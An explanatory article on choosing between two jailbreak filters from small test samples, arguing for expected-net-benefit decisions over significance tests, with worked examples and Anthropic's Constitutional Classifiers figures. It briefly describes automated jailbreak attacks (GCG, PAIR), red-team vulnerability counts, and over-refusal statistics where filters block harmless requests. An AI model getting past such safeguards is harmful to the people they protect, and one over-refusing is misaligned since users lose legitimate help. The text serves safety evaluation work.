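# Choosing between two safety measures from small evaluation samples without significance testing

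## Choosing between two safety measures on little data

A safety measure is any change intended to make an AI system safer, such as a filter on a chatbot's inputs and outputs, a training method or a monitoring rule. Developers often have two candidate measures for the same job and can use only one. They test both, usually on a few dozen or a few hundred cases, and one does better by a margin that could be due to chance. A number of statisticians and economists think the decision-maker should usually still choose the measure with the higher expected net benefit, meaning the value of the harm it prevents minus its side effects and other drawbacks. Many people with some statistical training would instead keep the current measure unless the difference is statistically significant, which these statisticians and economists consider the wrong standard for a choice.

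A hypothetical company runs a chatbot on a large language model, a system that generates text in reply to written prompts. The company worries about jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards and obtain something it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Filter B already protects the chatbot, and engineers have built filter A as a possible replacement. Testers draw 100 jailbreak attempts at random from a large pool and run 50 against each filter. Six succeed against A and eleven against B. The company must decide whether to replace B with A.

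The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the harmful output. It is 12% for A and 22% for B. A filter can also fail by blocking a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give the example "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?", which a crude filter might block for the word "stab". A filter that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of zero but would make the model unusable. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that A and B refuse equally many harmless requests and cost the same to run, and that switching is free.

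### Why the samples are small

Fifty attempts per filter is a realistic number, since Beyer and colleagues list published evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. One reason for such small samples is the amount of computation that attacks require. GCG, a widely used automated attack, searches for a string of text that breaks the model, and with its default settings it needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) per prompt. PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, requires less computation. It still needs up to 60 replies each from the attacking model and the target, or about 60,000 forward passes per prompt, and a third model has to judge the results.

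Other tests require more human labor than computing. An expert who writes jailbreaks by hand (a red-teamer) can produce only a limited number each week, and someone has to read a share of the outputs to check that the automated judge scored them correctly. If the system is an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools, each attempt is a full run of the task. Realistic scenarios are also scarce. The common test sets consist mainly of short, repetitive, one-message requests in English, and a tester can get more of these much more easily than cases that reflect what real attackers do.

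### The significance test on the two filters

The company wants to know each filter's true rate, the share of the whole pool of attempts that would succeed against it. The observed rates are point estimates, or single best guesses of the true rates based on the sample. Another sample of attempts would have produced somewhat different rates, and the standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate by chance.

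| | Filter A | Filter B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 50 | |
| Successful jailbreaks | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Attack success rate | 12% | 22% | 10 points |
| Standard error | 4.6 points | 5.9 points | 7.4 points |

For a rate *p* in *n* attempts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between two separate samples, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which here is √(0.12 × 0.88/50 + 0.22 × 0.78/50), or about 0.074. Filter A is ahead by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.4 points.

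A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that A and B have the same true attack success rate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions in the calculation are true, for instance that the testers drew the attempts at random. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress these other assumptions because a false one can raise or lower the p-value, just as a real difference between the filters can.

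Two common tests give different p-values for the same data. The two-proportion z-test pools the results (17 successes in 100 attempts) to estimate that the difference would have a standard error of 7.5 percentage points if the filters were equal. The observed lead is 1.33 times that, and a bell curve places about 18% of outcomes at least that far from zero in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.18. Fisher's exact test takes the 17 successes as given and calculates how often a random split of the 100 attempts into two groups of 50 would divide the successes at least as unevenly as 6 and 11. This happens about 29% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.29. The results differ because the bell curve only approximates the distribution of small counts. Someone who cares only whether A is better could use a one-sided version of either test, which halves the p-values to about 0.09 and 0.14.

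The significance level is the cut-off that testers choose in advance, by convention 0.05. If the p-value is at or below it, they reject the null hypothesis and call the difference statistically significant. All four p-values for the filters are above 0.05.

Such a test can go wrong in two ways. In a Type I error, the filters are equally good but the test comes out significant, so the company switches for no benefit. In a Type II error, filter A is better but the test comes out nonsignificant, so the company stays with a filter that stops fewer attacks. Power is the probability of a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. If the true rates were exactly 12% and 22%, a z-test with a 5% chance of a Type I error and 50 attempts per filter would have a power of about 26%, so it would miss the ten-point improvement about 74% of the time. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological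 Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, says medical trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of a Type I error and a 10 to 20% chance of a Type II error, and he finds nothing in the theory of testing to justify even that smaller imbalance.

### Two rules that disagree

Under the significance rule, a decision-maker keeps the current measure unless the new one is better by a statistically significant margin. Manski, an economist and long-standing critic of the rule, says it is standard practice in medicine. The established treatment remains the recommendation unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no better, and the US Food and Drug Administration decides on new drugs in much the same way. A company that follows this rule keeps filter B.

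A decision-maker who follows the empirical success rule chooses the option with the better average result in the sample. Six is fewer than eleven, so the company switches to filter A.

The two rules often agree. Both would have kept B if A had done worse, and both would have replaced B if A had done much better. They differ when A is ahead by too little to reach significance, which covers a wide range of results on small samples. With six successful jailbreaks against A, any count from 7 to 13 against B leaves A ahead, but not significantly so by the z-test. At 13 the p-value is 0.07, so the company keeps B. One more jailbreak against B lowers it to 0.046 and the company switches to A, though the evidence has barely changed.

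The significance rule also makes the choice depend on which filter was installed first. If the company had installed A first and were considering B as a replacement, the same results of six and eleven would lead it to keep A, which it rejects when B is already installed. There may be good reasons to favour the installed filter, but the test results don't provide any.

The usual significance test is a hybrid of two older ideas, which is part of the trouble. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace it to the 1920s and 1930s. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of the strength of evidence in a particular case, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule of behaviour that would limit how often errors occur over many repetitions. The significance rule belongs to the Neyman and Pearson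 tradition. It limits the rate of Type I errors as intended, but doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Abandon Statistical Significance* that any fixed threshold implies some trade-off between the two kinds of error, and that the right trade-off depends on the losses, benefits and probabilities in each case. Decision theorists account for these using expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) or regret (how much worse a choice is than the best one available).

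### Why a nonsignificant result is not evidence of no difference

The significance rule appeals to people partly because they misread "no significant difference" as "no difference" and conclude that they lose nothing by keeping B. In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued its first formal statement on a specific matter of statistical practice, published in Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. One of its six principles is that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a business or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Another addresses the misreading and states that a relatively large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better.

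Filter A did ten points better than filter B in the sample, and the null hypothesis of zero difference has a p-value of about 0.18. The hypothesis that A is better by 20 points is equally far from the observed result, so its p-value is also about 0.18. If that p-value were a reason to believe that the filters are equal, it would be just as good a reason to believe that A is better by 20 points. The hypothesis that fits the data best is a ten-point advantage for A, which has a p-value of 1. The 95% confidence interval, which contains every difference that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, lies mostly on A's side, running from about 5 points in favour of B to about 25 points in favour of A.

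The statement also warns that large effects can produce unimpressive p-values in small samples. If the testers had run 200 attempts against each filter and seen 24 and 44 successes, the rates would still be 12% and 22%, but the z-test's p-value would be about 0.008. The "not significant" result at 50 attempts is therefore partly due to the small sample. Several nonsignificant results can also be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies of the same effect, each with a p-value of 0.10, for which a standard formula gives a combined p-value of 0.01.

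The statement rules out a mechanical threshold but leaves open what should replace it, and it does not recommend the empirical success rule. The word "only" in the principle about decisions allows a p-value to be one consideration among several. Wasserstein and Lazar acknowledge that the drafters left out error types and power to keep the text simple, against the wishes of some contributors.

In studies of Australian students included in a review by Lytsy and colleagues, 39% of those who saw the outcome of a significance test took nonsignificant results to mean "no effect", compared with 13% of those who saw confidence intervals. Experienced researchers make related mistakes. In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, McShane and Gal (2016) surveyed researchers in medicine, economics, psychology and other fields, and found that a substantial majority disregarded or undervalued evidence that fell short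 of significance. The effect persisted but was weaker when they asked for a decision instead of a judgement about the evidence, especially when the outcome mattered to the respondent personally. Misreadings also occur in research on language models. In the survey behind *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), respondents read about a text classifier whose score rose from 38% to 39% with a p-value above 0.05, and the most popular interpretation of that p-value was one that the survey's designers scored as wrong.

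### Use, claim and deployment

Much of the dispute over significance goes away once the company decides separately which filter to use, whether to announce that A is better, and whether either filter is safe enough to deploy.

The company cannot avoid choosing a filter. Keeping B is also a choice, and attacks will get through in the meantime either way. Imbens (2021), in *Statistical Significance, p-Values, and the Reporting of Uncertainty*, discusses such decisions, including whether a technology company should change its search algorithm. He argues that the decision-maker needs the point estimate, a measure of its uncertainty and some sense of how robust it is, and that significance tests are "essentially irrelevant". For the filters, these inputs are the ten-point lead, the interval from −5 to 25, and a judgement about whether the 50 attempts resemble real attacks.

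Unlike the choice of filter, a public claim that A is better is optional. Readers elsewhere may rely on the claim without knowing how many filters the company tried or how it picked the result to report, and Imbens sees a limited but important role for p-values in such cases. He thinks that if people have good reason to believe a null hypothesis, only a very small p-value should persuade them to give it up. He sees little purpose in reducing the p-value to a yes or no. McShane and colleagues go further and would drop the significance threshold for publication too, partly because it distorts the estimates that pass it. With attack success rates like those of the two filters, a lead has to reach roughly 15 points to be significant in the z-test. A developer who published only significant results would therefore report a true ten-point improvement as one of about 15 points or more. The company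 can avoid this by publishing the counts, 6 and 11 out of 50, with the interval. It can also install A without claiming to have shown that A is better.

Whether a filter is safe enough to deploy depends on its own attack success rate, the harm a successful attack could do, and the level of risk the company or a regulator will accept, not on how it compares with the other filter. Filter A's attack success rate was 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 24%. If the chatbot could give real help to someone who wanted to build a weapon, a filter that may let through nearly a quarter of attacks could be unacceptable even if it were clearly better than filter B, and it might be right to restrict or withhold the chatbot. Both filters might be acceptable for a chatbot whose worst output is a rude joke.

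## The expected-utility argument for choosing without a significance test

Suppose the company has decided that either filter would be safe enough for its chatbot, and that it will run exactly one. Decision theorists would pick the filter with the higher expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here that is the filter with the lower expected attack success rate given everything the company knows, no matter how uncertain the company is about that rate.

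### Why only the average matters

The company doesn't know either filter's true rate, but before the test it has some idea of which rates are plausible. It can express this as a prior, a probability for each possible rate. After the test, it uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior, the updated probability of each rate given the results. It multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed result if that rate were the true one, then rescales the products so they add up to one.

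Let θ be a filter's true rate, *N* the number of jailbreak attempts the chatbot will face, and *h* the harm each successful attempt causes. The argument has four steps.

1. If every success does the same harm, the total harm to expect at a given rate is *Nh*θ, so the utility is −*Nh*θ. This is linear in θ: each extra percentage point does as much damage as the one before.
2. The company doesn't know θ, so it averages the utility over the posterior.
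3. The average of a linear function depends only on the average of its input. The expected utility is therefore −*Nh* × E(θ | data), where E(θ | data) is the posterior mean, the average of the possible rates weighted by their posterior probabilities.
4. *N* and *h* are the same for both filters, so the filter with the lower posterior mean has the higher expected utility.

The formula does not include the spread of the posterior. Suppose one filter is certain to let through 15% of attacks, and another is equally likely to let through 4% or 24%. Over 1,000 attacks, the first lets through 150, and the second lets through either 40 or 240, for an average of 140. The company should choose the second, even though it has a 50% chance of turning out worse.

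The first step can fail when the first success does nearly all the harm, as when ten attackers want the same dangerous recipe and the first to get it will post it online. The company should then minimise the chance of any success at all. That chance is about 80% with the 15% filter and about 64% with the uncertain one (the average of 34% and 94%). The spread now matters, and here it favours the uncertain filter. The company still has to compare expected utilities, which a significance test would not do.

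### The expected loss from each choice

A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable. With this prior, *s* successes in *n* attempts give a posterior mean of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 7/52, or 13.5%, for filter A and 12/52, or 23.1%, for filter B. Both are slightly above the observed rates because the prior's average is 50%. The company should expect 96 fewer successful attacks per 1,000 attempts with A than with B, so it should switch.

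The posterior for the difference between the filters has a standard deviation of about 7.4 points. If the posterior is close to a normal distribution, A is better with a probability of about 0.90, so there is still about a 10% chance that the company would replace the better filter with the worse one.

How much this matters depends on the size of the mistake. The expected loss of an option is the average amount by which the other option is better, counting zero whenever it isn't. In the 10% of cases where B is better, it is better by only about 3.5 points on average, so choosing A has an expected loss of about 0.35 points. In the other 90%, A is better by about 11 points on average, so keeping B has an expected loss of about 10 points. (For a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the first figure is *s*φ(*m*/*s*) − *m*Φ(−*m*/*s*), where φ is the height of the standard bell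 curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. Adding *m* gives the second.)

To justify keeping B on these numbers, the company would have to consider a point lost by wrongly switching about 29 times as bad as one lost by wrongly staying.

### When the better test result is not the better choice

The empirical success rule also picks A, and this agreement does not depend on the uniform prior. When both filters face the same number of attempts and the prior is symmetric between them, the one with fewer successes always has the lower posterior mean.

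If the two rates are 12% and 22%, a prior that treats the filters alike makes A and B equally likely to have the lower one. The observed result of six and eleven is about 38 times as probable if A has the lower rate as it is if B does. For any lower rate *x* and higher rate *y*, this factor is [*y*(1 − *x*)/(*x*(1 − *y*))]⁵, where 5 is the difference between the counts, and it is always greater than one. So for every pair of different rates, A is now more likely than B to have the lower one, and A's average rate after the update is lower than B's.

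This no longer holds if the samples are unequal. Suppose one new filter lets through 1 of 10 attacks and another lets through 24 of 200. The first has the better observed rate, 10% against 12%. With uniform priors, its posterior mean is 2/12, or 16.7%, while the second filter's is 25/202, or 12.4%. The prior affects the first estimate more because that filter was tested on only ten attacks. The company should choose the second filter because its posterior mean is lower.

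Prior knowledge about one option can also reverse the choice. Filter B is already in use, and the company may have tested it before. If only 8 of 100 attempts from the same pool had succeeded in an earlier test, the total against B would be 19 successes in 150 attempts, for a posterior mean of 20/152, or 13.2%. That is slightly below A's 13.5%, so the company should keep B even though it did worse in the latest test.

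Finally, replacing the filter may take engineering work. If the company considers that work as bad as a two-point increase in the attack success rate, A's expected advantage has to exceed two points to justify switching. The company can treat differences in side effects, such as over-refusal, the same way once it has put a value on them.

### Claxton's argument in health economics

Health economists have debated the same problem since the 1990s. A public health service with a fixed budget has to decide which treatments to pay for, often after a trial too small to show which works better. Textbooks used to recommend first testing whether the treatments differed in effectiveness. If the difference was not significant, the analyst treated them as equally effective and recommended the cheaper one, a method called cost-minimisation analysis.

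In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) rejected significance tests for choosing between treatments. He considered them arbitrary and irrelevant, according to Dakin and Wordsworth in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*. He proposed that the health service adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the decision and whether or not the differences are significant. The net benefit of a new treatment over an old one is *K*Δₑ − Δ_c, where Δₑ is the extra health it produces, Δ_c its extra cost, and *K* the amount the service will pay for one unit of health.

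Gabrio (2020), in *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, explains the reasoning. Like the company, the service cannot put off the choice, because patients need treatment in the meantime. If the new treatment has a positive estimated net benefit and the service rejects it for lack of significance, it gives up health or money that it could expect to gain. A wrong decision is equally bad in either direction, so it doesn't matter which treatment is current practice.

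A Type I error is also less harmful than it sounds. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* points out that if two interventions are truly equal, choosing one over the other has no consequences. A company that switches between two equally good filters because of a chance result loses only the cost of switching.

Dakin and Wordsworth apply the argument to a Scottish trial of treatments for unexplained infertility, with 580 couples. Insemination led to six more live births per 100 women than no treatment (p = 0.09). It also cost significantly more, at £5,604 per additional birth. Surveys have found that people value an additional birth at £10,000 or more. Even at £10,000, insemination has a positive expected net benefit of roughly £260 per couple (0.06 additional births times the £4,396 by which the value of each exceeds its cost), so Claxton's rule would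 recommend it. An analyst who treated the nonsignificant difference in births as zero would instead recommend no treatment because it is cheaper.

Claxton separated two decisions that a significance test combines. He argued that the choice of which option to use now should depend only on expected net benefit, and that uncertainty matters when deciding whether more research is worthwhile. For the infertility trial, Dakin and Wordsworth calculated that removing all uncertainty would be worth up to £11.4 million to UK patients over ten years. The health service could therefore offer insemination now and also consider paying for a further trial.

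Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, illustrate the separation with a statistician who has to catch a train. Past data suggest that one bus gets there in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, and the p-value for the difference is 0.6. If the buses are otherwise alike, the statistician should take the first one, and may want to record more journey times for the next trip.

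They also show how much data requiring significance could take. In an invented study of 600 men, using a statistical model to decide who needs a prostate biopsy spares a net 9 men in 100 the procedure, compared with a biopsy for everyone. For men who want a biopsy if their risk of aggressive cancer is at least 10%, the improvement has a p-value of 0.058. For those who want one at a risk of 7.5%, a study would need about 12,000 men to have reasonable power. At 5%, even 250,000 would be too few. Doctors who waited for significance would keep performing unnecessary biopsies for years.

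Vickers and colleagues still see a role for significance tests. They would compare only drugs that have already shown a benefit in clinical trials, which rely on such tests. They also warn that a model built from random noise can appear to have a high net benefit. The argument for choosing by expected net benefit therefore depends on someone having already screened out the worthless options, or on a prior that accounts for the lack of screening.

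The two questions are harder to separate when a decision is expensive to reverse. Dakin and Wordsworth discuss a trial of a steroid nasal spray in 217 children with glue ear, a build-up of fluid in the middle ear. The spray cost £347 per additional child cured, which would be good value if a cure was worth £1,000. But the probability that it cured more children than a placebo was at most 65%, and it did slightly worse than the placebo on a broader measure of health. They suggest that it may be right to use such a drug only in research, given the costs of licensing it, introducing it and possibly withdrawing it later. A developer can often replace a software filter and restore the old one within a day, so this exception would apply less often to filters than to drugs.

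### Disagreement about the prior

People can reasonably disagree about the prior, and it affects the posterior most when samples are small. Stevens (2018), in *Using evidence from randomised controlled trials in economic models*, argues that a decision requires no minimum amount of data, but that with little data the posterior will be reasonable only if the prior was. He warns against priors that analysts choose because they seem neutral. The uniform prior is an example. If the company applies it to both filters independently, it assumes a 25% chance that their true rates differ by more than 50 percentage points, which is hard to believe of two filters being seriously considered for the same job.

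However, most of this disagreement does not affect the choice between A and B. Both filters faced 50 attempts, so everyone who uses the same prior for both will choose A, whether they expect most filters to let through 5% of attacks or 50%. They will disagree about how much better A is, but that matters only if choosing A has drawbacks to weigh against the benefit.

People whose priors favour B may disagree about the choice, so the company can work out how strong a prior would have to be to change the decision. Vickers and colleagues describe this kind of check in an analysis of steroids for pregnant women who were at risk of early labour and also had a respiratory infection. The best estimate of the women's risk of needing intensive care on steroids was 22%, and that risk would have had to reach 32% for steroids to become the worse option. For the filters, an earlier test in which 8 of 100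 attempts against B succeeded would be just enough to justify keeping B, but one in which 9 succeeded would not. An engineer who wants to keep B therefore needs a reason about as strong as that earlier test, and colleagues can examine the reason.

A prior can also come from data on similar systems. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, used the answers of six language models to estimate where a new model ranks among them. With 20 questions, their method gave each model in the main comparison at least a 65% probability of holding its most likely rank. With ten or fewer, that probability fell below 50% for DeepSeek-R1. They had no independent record of the correct ranking, so these figures measure how confident the method was, not how often it was right. A company with test results from a dozen earlier filters could build a prior in a similar way,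 ideally before it sees the new results, so that nobody can choose a prior to favour the filter they prefer. Some economists avoid priors and judge a decision rule by its largest possible regret.

### Why the winner's estimate is too high

Another objection is that the option that looks best probably looks better than it is. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bid often comes from the one who most underestimated the cost. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in decision analysis. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate will tend to be too high, because people are more likely to choose an option when chance has raised its estimate.

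The error grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a company tests several filters on 50 attempts each, and every filter has a true attack success rate of 17%. The table gives the average observed rate of the best-performing filter.

| Filters tested | True rate of each | Average observed rate of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 17% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 17% | 9.3% |
| 30 | 17% | 7.1% |

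With 30 filters, the winner seems to let through fewer than half as many attacks as it really does.

A misleading estimate is not the same as a bad choice. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimizer's decisions are not the problem, only the over-optimistic estimate of their value. Smith and Winkler's simulations show the difference. They considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. Picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, against 33% for a random pick, but the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. (The original paper put this at 0.22, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, that paper, traced the mistake to an error in their simulation.)

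The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian. The company moves each estimate towards what it would have expected without the test, and moves it further when the data are noisier, an adjustment that statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose the company's prior for the true difference between A and B is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, meaning that it would be surprised by a difference of more than 10 points in either direction. The posterior mean of the difference is then

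observed difference × prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error) = 10 × 25/(25 + 55) ≈ 3.1 points.

| | Uniform priors | Prior standard deviation of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected advantage of A | 9.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability that A is better | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Expected loss from choosing A | 0.35 points | 0.55 points |
| Expected loss from keeping B | 10.0 points | 3.7 points |

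The sceptical prior cuts A's expected advantage by two thirds but leaves A ahead, because it multiplies a positive number by a fraction between zero and one. A prior with the same spread would reverse the ranking only if it were centred on an advantage for B of more than about 4.5 points.

The same holds for 30 filters if they all face the same number of attempts and the prior treats them alike. Shrinkage then leaves their order unchanged, and the company should still choose the one with the lowest observed rate. Having many candidates also helps the company choose a prior, because it can use their results to estimate how much filters really differ. With 50 attempts per filter and true rates around 17%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5.3 points between the observed rates. If the company sees a standard deviation of 5.3 points, it has little evidence of real differences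 and should shrink every estimate almost to the average. If it sees 7.3 points, the true rates vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points (the square root of 7.3² − 5.3²), and it should keep a little under half of each filter's distance from the average. A winner with an observed rate of 7% would then have an expected rate of about 12%.

To account for making 30 comparisons, a statistician using significance tests would require a smaller p-value from each. Stevens argues that the prior already accounts for them, and that the posterior mean has no bias on average over the prior. This holds even for the winner, but only if the prior describes the candidates correctly. A company that assumes its filters vary more than they do will still overestimate the one it picks.

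Requiring significance does not remove the inflation either, because only leads of roughly 15 points or more would pass the test. Shrinkage corrects the estimate directly, which can change the decision when switching is costly. If the company would replace B only for an improvement of at least 5 points, it would switch based on the observed lead of 10 points but keep B based on the shrunken estimate of 3 points.

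## Counting side effects and running costs

Filter A might stop more attacks than B only because it blocks more of everything. So far we have assumed that both filters refuse the same number of harmless requests and cost the same to run, but real filters often differ in both. Suppose A refuses an extra 0.5% of harmless requests. The company then has to decide whether stopping the additional attacks is worth turning away those additional users.

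### The net-benefit formula

The company can put everything on one scale by working out the benefits and drawbacks of switching for an average request. It should switch to A when

*q* × *h* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *c* × *r* + *k*

- *q* is the share of requests that are attacks, so 1 − *q* is the share that are harmless.
- *h* is the average harm a successful attack causes.
- *g* is the expected reduction in the attack success rate.
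- *c* is the cost of one wrongful refusal, mostly to a user who doesn't get help.
- *r* is the expected increase in the over-refusal rate.
- *k* is the added running cost per request, such as extra computing or slower replies.

The left side is the average harm A prevents per request, and the right side is A's average cost per request. The net benefit of switching is the left side minus the right.

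The value of *h* must be an average over all successful attacks, most of which may do no harm. If 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks do no harm and the other one does as much harm as a million wrongful refusals, *h* is 1,000 wrongful refusals.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and A costs no more to run than B. A million requests then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. With the uniform priors, A's expected advantage is 9.6 points, so it prevents 9.6 successful attacks per million requests. It also wrongly refuses about 5,000 more harmless requests, or about 520 for each attack it prevents. The company should therefore switch only if a successful attack does more harm than about 520 wrongful refusals. With the sceptical prior, which shrinks A's advantage to about 3 points, this break-even ratio rises to about 1,600.

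If the company counts each wrongful refusal as a 10-cent loss, A's 5,000 extra refusals cost $500, and A breaks even when a successful attack does $52 of harm. If A also needs an extra 0.02 cents of computing per request, the total cost rises to $700 and the break-even harm rises to about $73.

### When the filter that stops more attacks is the wrong choice

Suppose the chatbot's worst output is a rude joke, and the company considers one successful attack as bad as 100 wrongful refusals. The attacks that A prevents are then as bad as 960 wrongful refusals per million requests, but A adds 5,000. The company should keep B, even though it expects B to let more attacks through.

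A statistically significant result would not change this. In the larger test, with 24 and 44 successes in 200 attempts each, A's lead is significant. But its expected advantage with uniform priors rises only from 9.6 to 9.9 points, which lowers the break-even ratio from 520 to about 505.

Suppose the chatbot could help someone build a weapon, and the company considers a successful attack as bad as 10,000 wrongful refusals. The company should then switch to A based on the original 50 attempts per filter, despite the p-value of 0.18. Even with the sceptical prior, the attacks that A prevents per million requests are as bad as about 31,000 wrongful refusals, and A adds only 5,000.

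The larger test would still be useful to a company with the sceptical prior. The prior would shrink the observed lead less, to about 6.4 points, and the break-even ratio would fall from 1,600 to about 780. A company with a harm value of 1,000 would then switch from B, which it would have kept after the smaller test.

The company may also have more than two options. Many filters score each request and block it if the score is above a threshold. The company could lower B's threshold until B also refuses an extra 0.5% of harmless requests, and B might then stop as many attacks as A. Beyer and colleagues list ignoring this trade-off among the flaws that make comparisons of jailbreak defences unfair. To account for it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, before comparing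 how many jailbreaks each missed.

### Why separate tests can mislead

Testers might prefer to run separate significance tests on attack success and over-refusal. Manski describes a similar practice in medicine, where researchers name a primary outcome before a trial, such as the probability of illness, and test it for significance, but often evaluate secondary outcomes less formally. In his model of patient welfare, a test on illness alone makes sense only if patients care about nothing except whether they fall ill, and so give no weight to side effects such as bleeding. A company that tests only attack success likewise sets *c* and *k* to zero.

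Adding a second test does not solve the problem. Suppose testers run 250 harmless prompts through both filters. To show a significant difference at the 0.05 level, A would have to refuse at least six prompts that B answers, even if B refused none that A answers. If A's true refusal rate is 0.5 percentage points higher than B's, only about one such test in 500 will show a significant difference. The company would almost always find "no significant side effect", and might adopt A without weighing the 5,000 extra refusals per million requests.

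The result also depends on which outcome the testers treat as primary. The company keeps B if it requires proof that A stops more attacks, but switches to A on the same data if it will reject A only on proof that A refuses more harmless requests. Even if both differences were significant, the company would still need a way to weigh attacks against refusals, which neither test provides. A new filter can fail both tests while being slightly better than the old one on both outcomes, even though the company would then have no trade-off to make.

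### Side effects of real safeguards

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models that filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They are trained on examples that another model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early prototype that favoured robustness over usability. Red-teamers submitted 113 reports of attempted jailbreaks, and none got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site.

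A later version, built to block only information about chemical weapons, was much more usable. In automated tests, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

For a rough comparison, suppose again that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that real attacks succeed as often as those in the automated tests. Per million requests, the later version would prevent about 81 successful attacks and refuse 3,800 more requests, or about 47 refusals per attack prevented. The prototype would refuse 440,000 requests, or about 5,100 per attack prevented even if it stopped every attack.

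An overhead of 23.7% on a million requests costs as much as 237,000 ordinary replies, or about 2,900 replies per attack prevented. This expense outweighs the wrongful refusals unless avoiding one refusal is worth at least the price of 62 replies. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from Anthropic's public prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, rather than from an actual bill.

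Slower replies are also a running cost. Sharma and colleagues made low latency (a short delay before and during the reply) one of their design requirements. Their output filter scores each piece of a reply as the model writes it, so users can start reading before the reply is finished. If a filter adds a delay, the company can include that delay in *k* by estimating what users would give up to avoid it.

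The 2026 successor costs much less to run. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The last-generation system checks requests and replies with separate filters, while the exchange classifier reads each reply together with the request. The two-stage cascade screens everything with a cheap filter and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. The production system is also a cascade, but its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model it protects. In the table, a vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

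| System | Computing overhead (last generation = 100) | Vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The production system's refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system runs on real traffic without affecting what users see. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* presents it as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% refusal rate of the last-generation system in the new comparison. The 0.38% came from different filters with different thresholds, on earlier traffic.

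The 0.05% is also a share of all requests, including real attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, correct refusals could make up to a fifth of the 0.05%.

The last two rows of the table give a real example of the kind of choice the company faces. The production system had the lower rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are tiny. If the two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the production system about half the time. The systems also protected different models. The production system refuses 140 more requests per million but needs about an eighth as much computing.

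Suppose a reply costs one cent to generate and the last-generation system adds 23.7% to that cost, as estimated in 2025. The cascade then adds 6.6% and the production system 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of 1%. The production system therefore saves about $580 per million requests compared with the cascade, or $4 for each extra refusal. If a wrongful refusal costs less than $4, the production system is the better choice even without a gain in robustness.

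An average refusal rate can hide large differences between users. The 2025 classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points overall, but Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. The average is still the right figure for *r*, but a company that expects many of the extra refusals to affect working chemists may want a higher value for *c*.

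Over-refusal sometimes rises with safety, but not always. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, in a set of cybersecurity tests, its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. In July Anthropic reported that Opus 5 handled harmful requests well and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

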